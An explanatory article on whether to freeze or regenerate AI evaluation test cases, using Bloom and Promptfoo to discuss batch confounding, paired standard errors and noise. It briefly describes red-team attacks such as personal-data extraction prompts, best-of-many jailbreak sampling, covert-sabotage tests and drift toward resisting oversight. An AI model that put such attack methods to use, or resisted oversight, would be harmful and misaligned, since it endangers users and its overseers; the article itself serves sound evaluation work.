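# Freezing or regenerating evaluation test cases: comparability, variance and the attribution of score changes

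## What does it mean to freeze or to regenerate a set of test cases?

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator gives it a set of situations, called test cases, then records and scores what it does. In many evaluations another model writes the test cases, especially in tests for harmful or misaligned behaviour, where writing them by hand takes researchers a lot of time. Freezing the test cases means storing them and giving the same ones to every later model. Regenerating them means having the writing model produce new ones for each run, usually from the same instructions. The choice affects what a difference between two scores can mean.

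### One test with 200 cases

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot encourages delusions. A *case* is one test item, either a prompt or a longer scenario with its instructions, environment and scoring rule. In one case, a user might say she talks to her dog by telepathy and ask for help developing the gift. The team gives a description of the behaviour to a *generator*, the model or program that writes cases, and gets 200 back. The cases from one run of a generator make up a *batch*. The cases used to compute a score are its *case set*, whatever their origin.

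The model under test is the *target model*. A *rollout model* plays the user when a case runs over several turns, and supplies what the tools return when the target can call tools, such as a file reader. A *judge*, which can be a model, a program or a person, then reads each conversation and scores it. If the judge marks 40 of the 200 conversations as failures, the score is 20%.

Another 200 cases from the same generator would have given a somewhat different number. The usual measure of how different is the *standard error*: roughly, the typical distance between the score on a sample of cases and the score that an unlimited supply of such cases would give. For a failure rate *p* on *n* independent cases it is

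$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or about 2.8 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the score give the customary 95% interval, here about 14.5% to 25.5%. Halving the error would take four times as many cases.

The formula accounts only for random variation in which cases this one generator produces. Generating more cases will not show whether they resemble anything real users write. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which generated cases often are not.

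### Bloom: new cases from a stored recipe

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, regenerates test cases by default. A model runs each of its four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025).

In the first stage, called understanding, a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, then writes a fuller account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, partly to keep the models on task and partly to stop them from refusing the work on safety grounds.

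In the ideation stage, a model invents the scenarios. Each scenario describes the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts), the environment, and an example of how the behaviour might appear. A diversity setting controls how many scenarios are distinct. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 has ten distinct scenarios and four slightly altered copies of each. The 200 cases in the running example would then come from 40 distinct scenarios, and 2.8 points would probably understate the error because near-copies tend to succeed or fail together.

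Next, in the rollout stage, the rollout model writes the actual system prompt and the first user message, then plays the user and any tools until it reaches the turn limit or elicits the behaviour. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour and can also score secondary qualities such as realism. Another model reviews the whole suite and writes a report. The main result is the elicitation rate, which is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The 20% in the running example is an elicitation rate.

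For the release, Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours. They generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each pair of model and behaviour, so two models in the same chart may have been tested on different cases.

The *seed configuration* stays constant between Bloom runs. This file holds the behaviour description, the example transcripts, the choice of model for each stage, and settings such as conversation length and reasoning effort. Unlike a random seed, it does not make a program repeat exactly the same sequence of random draws. Gupta and colleagues ask users always to cite a Bloom score together with the configuration used to produce it.

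The same configuration gives different transcripts because the ideation model can write different scenarios on each run and the rollout model adapts to what the target has just said. The target, like most language models in ordinary use, also samples its wording, so it can answer the same message in different ways. Anthropic describes Bloom as reproducible in the sense that another team can run the same configuration and measure the same underlying behaviour. Gupta and colleagues repeated whole suites to test whether the resulting scores are close enough to compare.

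They acknowledge that Bloom does not guarantee identical conditions across runs and will not reliably change exactly one word between two cases. Users who need that control can use a static option, in which they configure the ideation model to specify exact prompts and instruct the rollout model to use them verbatim. This works only for single-turn cases, which have one user message and one reply. It also relies on a model following an instruction to copy text, which is a weaker guarantee than a program pasting it in.

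### What an evaluator can freeze

Bloom's default and its static option are two of several setups that differ in how much they store. The table below lists these setups in order, from the one that stores the least to the one that stores the most.

| What the evaluator stores | What a new run can still change |
|---|---|
| The seed configuration | The scenarios and everything that follows from them |
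| The scenario descriptions | The wording of the opening prompts, and the rest of the conversation |
| The exact system prompt and first user message | Every later user message and every simulated tool result |
| A conversation prefix: all turns up to a chosen point | The target's next reply |
| The whole environment: files, working tools, starting state, any scripted user | What the target does, and what follows from it under fixed rules |

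In every row, the target can still give different answers to the same input, and a model judge can give different scores to the same answer.

A later version of Bloom encourages researchers to store the scenario descriptions. According to *Pipeline*, Meridian Labs' manual page for that version, each scenario is a text file that the researcher can read, edit or delete. If scenario files already exist, the generating command stops with an error unless the user adds an option to overwrite them. This reverses the earlier default, so the scenarios now stay the same until someone deliberately replaces them. The same step also writes the judge's rubric, which describes what earns a 2 or an 8 for the behaviour. Overwriting can therefore replace the rubric along with the scenarios, which is easy to miss when comparing two scores labelled with the same behaviour.

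Meridian Labs recommends leaving finished scenarios in place "for long-term reproducibility". This makes the scenarios reproducible but not the conversations, because the rollout model (the *auditor* in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*) still plays the user live. When Gupta and colleagues gave the same 50 scenarios per behaviour to four different rollout models, the scores shifted substantially.

### Why a stored opening does not fix a conversation

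Storing the exact opening prompt freezes a single-turn test case, but in a longer case it fixes only the first message.

The setup in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a test of how AI models affect the people who talk to them, makes the reason easy to see. The researchers held the simulated user's model, prompt templates and settings fixed for every target. Write *u* for a user message, *v* for a target reply, and *H* for the history so far, so that after *t* turns

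$$H_t = ((u_1, v_1), \ldots, (u_t, v_t))$$

The simulator draws each new message *u*ₜ from a distribution that depends on the scenario and the history *H*ₜ₋₁. The history is empty at the first turn, so the target has no influence on the user's opening message. From the second turn onward, the history includes the target's replies. Two targets that answer the opening message differently will get different second messages, and their conversations can diverge further in later turns.

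In the case of the woman with the telepathic dog, one target expresses gentle doubt, and the simulated user argues back, offers evidence and grows upset. Another target is delighted for her, and she goes on to ask whether she should quit her job to practise. Both conversations began with the same stored sentence, but they have become different tests, and the second target arguably faces the harder one.

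Conversation length can also vary, because Bloom's rollout model may stop once it judges that it has drawn out the behaviour. In tests for self-preferential bias (a model favouring its own work when it should be neutral), Gupta and colleagues found that 45% of the conversations planned for 25 turns ended early for this reason.

An evaluator who wants identical input beyond the first turn has to store the later turns too. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), automatic tests of dialogue systems before large language models gave the system a human-written history and scored one response. MT-Bench, a widely used chat benchmark, instead uses user messages written in advance, which the SimulatorArena researchers criticise for producing unnatural, shallow conversations. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a test of programs that choose which model should answer each turn, has one track that uses stored conversations.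 Nine models answered every recorded turn of 3,996 conversations in its original context, and a judge rated the answers, so scoring a new program mostly means looking up ratings. A second track uses a live simulated user, because a model's reply can change what the user asks next and a recording cannot show that.

The origin of a stored prefix affects the score. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how well models keep track of a user's situation, researchers took the user's turns from a conversation with one model and replayed them to another. In a separate condition, they gave the new model the whole dialogue, including the first model's replies, and scored only its final answer. The effects were large, raising some scores and lowering others. The researchers concluded that reusing conversations makes the result depend on the model that took part in the original. When they replaced the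 simulated user with fixed templates that delivered the scenario's information, scores rose by 7.0 points. They took this as a sign that the test had become easier.

A stored history may help a target by sparing it the mistakes in its own earlier replies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared three conditions: the target produced the history itself, received user and assistant turns written by GPT-5.5, or received those user turns with the substance of the assistant's turns removed. On one of the benchmark's dimensions, most models did better under both fixed conditions than with their own histories, probably because their intermediate replies had carried outdated information forward. This is awkward for a safety evaluation, where going wrong gradually over a long conversation may be the behaviour of interest.

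The ranking of models can change as well. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, kept every user turn and plot event fixed and rewrote only the character's earlier lines, once well and once badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good history and below it after the bad one. The judge also scored identical weak replies lower when shown the good history, which the target had not written, apparently because the contrast was sharper. This effect was smaller than that of the replies themselves (0.16 points against 0.49).

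Stored prefixes are still useful despite these results, because they give every target the same input, unlike a user who reacts to each target's replies. But the evaluator then measures how a model continues a conversation it did not take part in, which may differ from how it behaves in its own conversations.

Freezing the whole environment avoids part of this trade-off. If the target works on real files with working programs, and the evaluator resets everything to the same starting state before each run, the case still responds to what the target does, but by fixed rules, so the same command on the same files gives the same result. Bloom does not offer this, because the rollout model makes up the tool results during the run. In the later version, the stored scenario includes the tool definitions and guidance on how to simulate their output, but two runs can still make the same tool call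 and get different results. Real environments are laborious to build. SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage by AI agents, has 17 environments, and Gupta and colleagues cite it among the existing evaluations whose limited number or high cost led them to automate the work. Conversation has no full equivalent, since nobody has a fixed rule for what a person would reply.

### Two commands in promptfoo

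Promptfoo, a testing tool from a company that OpenAI has announced it is acquiring, lets users choose between frozen and regenerated test cases with two commands. The tool is used for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It generates hostile prompts, such as attempts to extract personal data, and its main score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed.

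Promptfoo's `redteam run` command generates test cases and then evaluates the target on them, while `redteam eval` only evaluates, by default using cases from a stored file. *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, Promptfoo's guide to detecting changes in a deployed model's behaviour, recommends `redteam eval` for every run after the first, warning that regenerating the cases adds "variation that can mask or simulate drift". An easier batch can hide a real decline in the model, and a harder one can make an unchanged model appear to have declined.

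Promptfoo's *Command line* lists an option for `redteam run` that forces generation "even if no changes are detected". The option is off by default, so the command may well reuse the old cases when the configuration is unchanged and a stored file is available. The drift guide's sample script for nightly checks runs this command on a fresh copy of the project's code. Unless the team has saved the case file with that code, the script would generate a new batch every night, against the guide's own advice. Each generated file carries an identifier and its creation time, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, so a team can tell that scores with different identifiers come from different batches.

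Promptfoo suggests freezing test cases only temporarily, running the stored cases daily and regenerating them weekly or monthly to keep up with current attack techniques. Running the same cases each day shows whether the model has become worse since the day before. Regenerating them helps cover what the model may meet next, which older cases are poorly suited to do. Anthropic gives a similar reason for building Bloom. Fixed evaluations can end up in the training data of later models, or the models can improve until the test no longer probes what it was meant to. Gupta and colleagues suggest regenerating suites with more complexity and realism as models advance.

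Deliberately making a test set harder over time improves coverage but makes trends harder to read, because the failure rate can rise even when the model hasn't changed. The sample script in Promptfoo's guide fails the check when more than 15% of attacks succeed. Suppose 12% of the stored attacks succeed all week, then 17% of Sunday's new batch do. The check fails, but the team can't tell from the score alone whether the model has weakened or the attacks have improved.

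## Why can a score change not be attributed when the model and the cases change together?

A team that tests every new version of its chatbot on a new batch of test cases can't tell whether a change in score came from the version or the batch. Making the batches larger doesn't solve this. Writing the score as a sum shows why.

### The score as a sum

Start from version 1 of a chatbot tested on batch A, and suppose the team then moves to version 2 and batch B. Every score in the comparison has the form

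$$S = \mu + \alpha + \beta + \gamma + \varepsilon$$

The overall level μ is the failure rate of version 1 on batch A. The *model effect* α applies only when the team tests version 2, and the *batch effect* β only when it uses batch B. The *interaction* γ applies only when the team tests version 2 on batch B, and covers whatever the first two effects don't explain. It could arise, for example, if batch B contains many medical questions and version 2 has had extra medical training. The last term, ε, is noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses a similar but longer sum to study benchmarks scored by a judge model, with terms for the system, the item, the judge and their combinations.

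Without the noise, there are four possible scores:

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | μ | μ + β |
| Version 2 | μ + α | μ + α + β + γ |

A team that regenerates its cases sees only the top-left and bottom-right scores. The difference between them is α + β + γ, which gives the team one number for three unknowns, or for two if it assumes there is no interaction. Under that assumption, if the score rose by ten points, a model effect of 7 and a batch effect of 3 would fit the data exactly as well as a model effect of 3 and a batch effect of 7. *Is it species or is it batch?* (Irizarry, 2015) explains the same problem in genetics this way. Statisticians call two such effects *confounded*. Even a million cases in each batch would only measure the total more precisely, without showing how much of it comes from each effect.

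### False alarms and hidden regressions

Suppose version 1 fails 20% of batch A and version 2 fails 26% of batch B. This looks like a regression of six points. The team then runs each version on the other's batch as well, and both batches are large enough for noise to be negligible:

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20% | 27% |
| Version 2 | 19% | 26% |

Both versions fail 7 points more often on batch B than on batch A, and version 2 fails 1 point less often than version 1 on either batch. The change of batch therefore raised the failure rate by 7 points and the change of model lowered it by 1, which gives the 6-point rise the team first saw. Without the two extra runs, the team might have held back the better model.

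The error can also go the other way. Suppose version 1 fails 20% of batch A and version 2 fails 18% of batch B, an apparent improvement. In the extra runs, version 1 fails 12% of B and version 2 fails 26% of A. Version 2 is 6 points worse on both batches, but the new batch is 8 points easier, which masks the decline. In a safety test this is probably the more dangerous mistake, because a team has little reason to investigate a score that got better.

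*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the 1986 results of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what US schoolchildren can do, suggested a substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds and a slight rise among 13-year-olds. A panel of experts blamed changes in the test's design and administration. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, objected that the declines were real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). She seems to have been partly right, since a later analysis found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988 (Education Week, 1990).

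The assessors had reused questions from 1984 but asked them in a different order and context, and Zwick (1992) attributes part of the apparent drop to those changes. The later analysis ended with the advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." For an AI evaluation, this means that storing the wording of a question is not enough if the system prompt or the preceding turns change.

### Why a statistical correction does not help

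Subtracting each batch's average score to correct for differences in difficulty does not work when each batch is used to test only one model version. The batch average is then that version's score, so both versions come out at zero and the correction removes the model effect along with the batch effect.

The same problem arose in a genetics study, described by Irizarry, which concluded that a tissue resembles other tissues of the same species more than it resembles the same organ in another species. Two other researchers, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man, found that the human and mouse samples had been sequenced in different lanes or on different instruments. After they applied a standard batch correction, the samples grouped almost perfectly by tissue. They pointed out that the correction would also have removed any real difference between the species.

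Such corrections work when every batch contains samples from every group, as *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* states. *When no answer is better than a wrong answer* found that the traditional methods cannot identify confounding and often add or remove effects inappropriately when the groups overlap little. Someone later repeated the species study on a small scale without tying species to instrument, and the new data supported the original conclusion. A confounded comparison can therefore be right, but nobody could have known that from the first data. Likewise, a 6-point rise on a new batch may reflect a better model, but nobody can tell from that score alone.

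### When the versions differ more on some cases than on others

Now change one number in the first example, so that version 2 fails 22% of batch B instead of 26%.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20% | 27% |
| Version 2 | 19% | 22% |
| Advantage of version 2 | 1 point | 5 points |

The interaction is 4 points, the difference between the two advantages, so there is no longer a single model effect to report. The average advantage is 3 points, but that assumes an equal mix of the two batches, which there is no particular reason to choose. If real users' messages resemble batch B, 5 is the better estimate. The team should report both numbers and try to find out what differs between the batches. With only the two original scores, 20% and 22%, it would still have concluded that the model had regressed, even though the model is better on both batches.

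An apparent interaction can also be noise. Anand had each judge score every answer three times because a single score would not separate the highest-order interaction from noise.

Interactions between models and tests are often large. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable models' reasoning scores are, the largest identified sources of variation in scores were the difficulty of individual items and the interactions of systems with benchmarks and items. Differences between repeated runs accounted for only 0.6% of the variation across models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an analysis of five models on four benchmarks, the interaction of model and benchmark made up about 58.8% of the random variance. Both analyses compare whole benchmarks, which differ from one another far more than two batches from one seed configuration should. They are therefore a reason to check for an interaction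 between batches, but weak evidence of its size.

### Three sources of a batch effect

Two batches from an unchanged generator contain different cases by chance. If a model fails 20% of the time, its scores on two batches of 200 independent cases will typically differ by about 4 points. With 20,000 cases in each batch, the difference falls to about 0.4 points, because the mix of easy and hard cases in a large batch is close to the generator's long-run mix.

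Some chance variation affects a whole batch at once. A model inventing scenarios might settle early on workplace disputes and stay with them for the rest of the run. For *k* batches of *n* cases each, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{kn}$$

where the first variance is between batches and the second between cases within a batch. The first term doesn't contain *n*, so only more batches reduce it. Anand found the equivalent for judges: the error from a judge's particular leanings towards some systems depends on the number of judges, and with a single judge it remains however many items the benchmark has.

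Changing the generator, through a new model version, a reworded prompt or a different setting, can change the long-run mix of cases. Suppose version 1 would fail 20% of everything the old generator could write and 27% of everything the new one could. Larger batches, or more batches from the new generator, then bring the measured batch effect closer to 7 points, not to zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging within one design reduces random error, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as which model to use, shrinks only with averaging over several designs.

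A modest change in the mix of cases is enough to move the score. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) measured how often models leak personal data under six kinds of request, using *SSP-Bench*, a system that writes new safety, security and privacy tests on each run. On average, models leaked the data 93.9% of the time when asked to paraphrase a confidential record, and 14.9% of the time when the request was framed as a database query. If a changed generator replaced database queries with paraphrases in a tenth of all cases, the average leak rate would rise by about 8 points with no change in any model. GPT-5's rate would rise by more than 9 points, because it leaked the data 0.0% of the time on database queries and 93.4% on paraphrases. Since the rise differs between models, the new mix would create an interaction as well as a batch effect.

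The number of attempts per case matters too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. The first counted as successful if the best of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the second had a single response. For a request that works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

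$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

An evaluator who raises the number of attempts between two model versions can produce a large "regression" without changing the model or the requests.

The generator can change even if the seed configuration stays the same. If the configuration file names a model that a company hosts, the company may update that model. Gupta and colleagues' tests with different rollout models, discussed in a later section, give an idea of how much such a change can matter.

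Some generators adapt to their target by trying an attack, looking at the target's answer and revising the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that takes in a model, a set of prompts and a judge, and returns a set of attacks. In a *direct* attack, that model is the target itself, and in a *transfer* attack it is another model. With direct attacks, changing the target therefore produces a new batch of cases even if the generator's code and settings stay the same. Generating more cases gives a more precise estimate of how often this generator defeats this target, but it doesn't remove the difference between the two batches.

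Crossing the batches is less informative here, because giving version 2 the attacks built against version 1 turns a direct attack into a transfer attack, which is a different and probably easier test. The uncrossed comparison may be exactly what a security team wants, though. If the team wants to know how well each version withstands an attacker who adapts, the attacker's procedure and budget should stay constant, and each version should face attacks built against it. The result then concerns that attacker and can't be read as a difference on any common set of cases.

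Deniz and colleagues use a compromise in which the generator adjusts the difficulty of its cases to the answers of a small panel of models. They later rank only models outside that panel, so the cases do not adapt to the models being ranked.

They also accept that a disagreement between rankings on an old and a new benchmark does not show whether the models or the construction of the benchmark caused it. They propose checking where the rankings disagree, and suspecting the benchmark if the disagreement is confined to certain kinds of test and the models if it is spread evenly. This is a sensible first check, but either pattern can have the other cause. A generator that writes more persuasive prompts could raise failure rates everywhere, and extra training on one topic could change a model's behaviour on that topic alone.

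### What freezing secures

With frozen cases, the batch effect is the same in both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes it. In the last version of the example, a team that had stored batch A would find version 2 better by 1 point, while a team with batch B would find it better by 5. Each result is correct for its own cases. Freezing lets a team measure the difference between two models on the stored cases, apart from noise and provided that the judge and the other conditions haven't changed either. It doesn't establish the difference on other cases or identify the cause inside the model.

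Researchers gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The cases were frozen, so new questions could not explain the drop. But every number was prime, so a model could score well by always guessing "prime". *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical response, tested both versions on 500 composite numbers as well. It found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the June version did better on the composite numbers.

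The revised paper, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, uses 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy on the whole set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the primes gave the same results as before, the composites must have gone from about 70% to nearly 100%:

| | Primes | Composites (calculated) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
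| June | 2.4% | nearly 100% | 51.1% |
| Change | −95 points | +29 points | −33 points |

All three changes are accurate for the cases they were measured on, and the last depends on using equal numbers of primes and composites. Scores also depend on which composites are used. The critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30, and the March version got almost all of their composites wrong. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March version usually classified the even ones correctly.

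The two sides also disagreed about the cause. Chen and colleagues pointed to a change in how GPT-4 followed the instruction to reason step by step. The average answer had shrunk from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 8.6 points instead of 33. The critics confirmed that the June version skipped the steps, but argued that the March version had only listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. They thought OpenAI's later training had changed which answer the model guessed, and that the model had always been poor at identifying primes. Both explanations fit the scores on the stored questions.

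A deployed chatbot's score can change for still more reasons, because the model is only one part of it. For a rise in the attack success rate, Promptfoo lists a model update that weakened safety training, a disabled guardrail (a filter around the model) and a changed prompt. Stored cases help the team tell these causes apart. For example, the team can restore the old prompt, change nothing else, and run the same attacks again to see whether the rate goes back down.

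## How much precision is gained by testing two models on the same cases?

Testing both versions of a chatbot on the same stored set removes the batch effect and reduces the random error in the comparison. Related versions tend to fail many of the same cases, so if the set happens to contain too many hard ones, both failure rates rise and the difference between them changes little.

With 200 cases and a 20% failure rate, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points when each version gets its own cases. On shared cases it is about 2.2 points, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the two versions' results.

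### Where the gain comes from

Score each case 1 if the version fails it and 0 if it passes, so that a version's average score is its failure rate. Write σ₁² and σ₂² for the variances of the two versions' scores from case to case. If each version gets its own *n* independent cases, nothing links the two averages, and the variance of their difference *D* is the sum of their variances:

$$\text{Var}(D_{\text{separate}}) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{n}$$

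If both versions get the same cases, the team can subtract case by case. *D* is then the average of *n* differences, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(D_{\text{shared}}) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_1, s_2)}{n}$$

The formulas are otherwise identical, so the gain in precision comes entirely from the covariance term. The covariance is positive when the versions tend to fail the same cases and zero when their failures are unrelated. If each version tended to fail where the other passed, the covariance would be negative and sharing the cases would increase the error.

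In the example both variances are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the covariance is 0.7 × 0.16:

$$SE_{\text{separate}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.16}{200}} = 0.040 \qquad SE_{\text{shared}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.16 \times (1 - 0.7)}{200}} \approx 0.022$$

With separate cases, the team would need about 667 for each version to reach the same precision.

These formulas are standard statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set them out for language models, and later work on the subject builds on his. He estimates the error of a paired comparison directly from the case-by-case differences *d*:

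$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Suppose version 1 fails 40 of the 200 stored cases and version 2 fails 52, a rise from 20% to 26%, with this overlap:

| | Version 2 fails | Version 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 fails | 35 | 5 |
| Version 1 passes | 17 | 143 |

The versions disagree on 22 cases, and version 2 does worse on 17 of them. The paired standard error is 2.3 points, so the 6-point rise is 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If the same two totals had come from separate cases, the standard error would be 4.2 points and the rise only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A team has to keep each version's result on every case to calculate the smaller error, because the totals of 40 and 52 don't show how often the versions disagree.

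### The floor under separate batches

So far the separate cases have all been independent draws from one unchanging source. Suppose instead that each batch also shifts the failure rate up or down as a whole, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 3 points are an assumption here, and the next section turns to measured values. Two batches bring two such shifts:

$$SE = \sqrt{0.04^2 + 2 \times 0.03^2} \approx 0.058$$

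The error is now 5.8 points. Adding cases reduces only the first term under the root, so the error can't fall below √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points. With one shared batch, the shift cancels and the error stays at 2.2 points.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For a real change of 3 points, the example then requires:

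- about 840 cases if both versions share them;
- about 2,800 cases for each version if the cases are separate but there is no batch effect;
- at least 16 batches for each version if there is one, however large the batches are.

(Miller's own example of this calculation contains a slip. With a correlation of 0.5 he has pairing cut the variance by a third, where his formula gives a half. The 969 questions he asks for should be about 727.)

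### Data noise and prediction noise

A model can answer the same case differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation between cases. *Data noise* comes from which cases happen to be in the set, and *prediction noise* from the model's varying answers to a given case. By the law of total variance, the two add up exactly:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big(E[s \mid x]\big)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{E_x\big[\text{Var}(s \mid x)\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

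Here *x* is the case, and *E*[*s* | *x*] is the share of answers that would be failures if the team ran the case very many times.

As an extreme example, suppose one chatbot always fails the same 40 of the 200 cases and always passes the other 160, while another has a 20% chance of failing any case. Both have a failure rate of about 20% with a standard error of 2.8 points, but the first has only data noise and the second only prediction noise. If the team runs the same cases again, the first chatbot's failure rate stays the same, while the second's typically moves by a few points.

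Pairing can cancel only data noise. The same cases may be hard for both versions, but prediction noise, the random variation in each version's answers, is independent between them. For two chatbots of the second kind, sharing the cases therefore gains no precision. In a multi-turn case, a live rollout model's outputs also vary between runs, which has much the same effect as prediction noise.

To apply this to the running example, suppose that data noise makes up 0.12 of each version's variance of 0.16, and prediction noise the other 0.04. The covariance of 0.112 removes nearly all the data noise from the paired difference:

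$$\text{Var}(d) = \underbrace{2 \times (0.12 - 0.112)}_{0.016} + \underbrace{2 \times 0.04}_{0.08} = 0.096$$

Dividing this by 200 gives the same 2.2 points as before. Prediction noise makes up five-sixths of the remaining variance, but only a quarter of the variance of either score.

### What repeated answers can and cannot reduce

If the team runs each case *K* times and averages the results, the prediction noise is divided by *K*. The data noise stays the same. With the split assumed above, the standard errors of the difference, in points, are:

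| | 1 answer per case | 10 answers per case | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 200 cases | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate cases, no batch effect | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Separate batches, batch effect of 3 points | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Averaging helps far more when the cases are shared, because pairing has already removed most of what averaging can't.

Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and a model that solves half of them:

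| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

He points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used unpaired intervals of about ±7 points on this test, which are too wide to distinguish many of the models in its tables.

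Sampling more answers per question does not reduce data noise, the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of a single model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

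Ten answers to each of 200 cases take as many runs as one answer to each of 2,000 cases, but in the example, the 2,000 cases would give a paired error of 0.7 points instead of 1.1. New cases are therefore the better use of the runs if a generator can easily supply more independent ones. Repeated answers make most sense when good cases are scarce or when the team has to keep using a set it froze earlier.

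Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, does not reliably reduce the total noise. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero makes a model always right on some questions and always wrong on the others. The prediction noise disappears, but the data noise triples, leaving the total unchanged. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was similar. Changing the temperature may also change the behaviour being tested.

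With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every question. Sampling enough answers would show that the second is better, but the team would still have to decide whether one point matters.

### How large the gain is in practice

Wang compared pairs of models on many existing tests and found that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on 500 software-repair tasks, it was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. With one answer per task, the difference between those two runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging over five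 successive training checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Successive versions of a chatbot are probably more like these two training runs than like models from rival companies.

He also offers a rule of thumb for comparisons with one answer per case. The standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single score:

$$SE(A - B) \approx SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This follows from a simple model of question difficulty that fits his data well. In it, a tested model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, in proportions that make data noise and prediction noise each half the variance of its score. If the same questions are hard for the other model, the data noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The prediction noise from both models remains, and its total variance equals that of one score.

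For the running example, the rule gives 2.8 points, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The figure of 2.2 points, which assumes a correlation of 0.7, is therefore somewhat optimistic unless the two versions are unusually consistent.

The gain can be smaller still. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Pairing reduced the error from roughly 1.6 points to 1.28, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with either method. The models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly, and some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, which don't coincide between models.

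Only three of the five differences remained significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected paired tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, and corrected tests did so 4% of the time. A team that compares every new version with all the earlier ones on its frozen set needs the same correction.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so his proportions may not hold for tests of behaviour, but one recent behavioural study points the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether further training had made two small models more self-interested or less willing to accept human oversight. Most of the noise in its comparisons came from the models' own randomness, and the model that classified the answers contributed 2 to 16% of the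 noise.

### When many cases are variants of a few scenarios

All the errors above were calculated as if the cases were independent, but at Bloom's diversity setting of 0.2 the 200 cases are five versions each of 40 scenarios. A model that encourages the woman who says her dog is telepathic will probably also encourage a man who says the same of his cat, so the second case adds little information.

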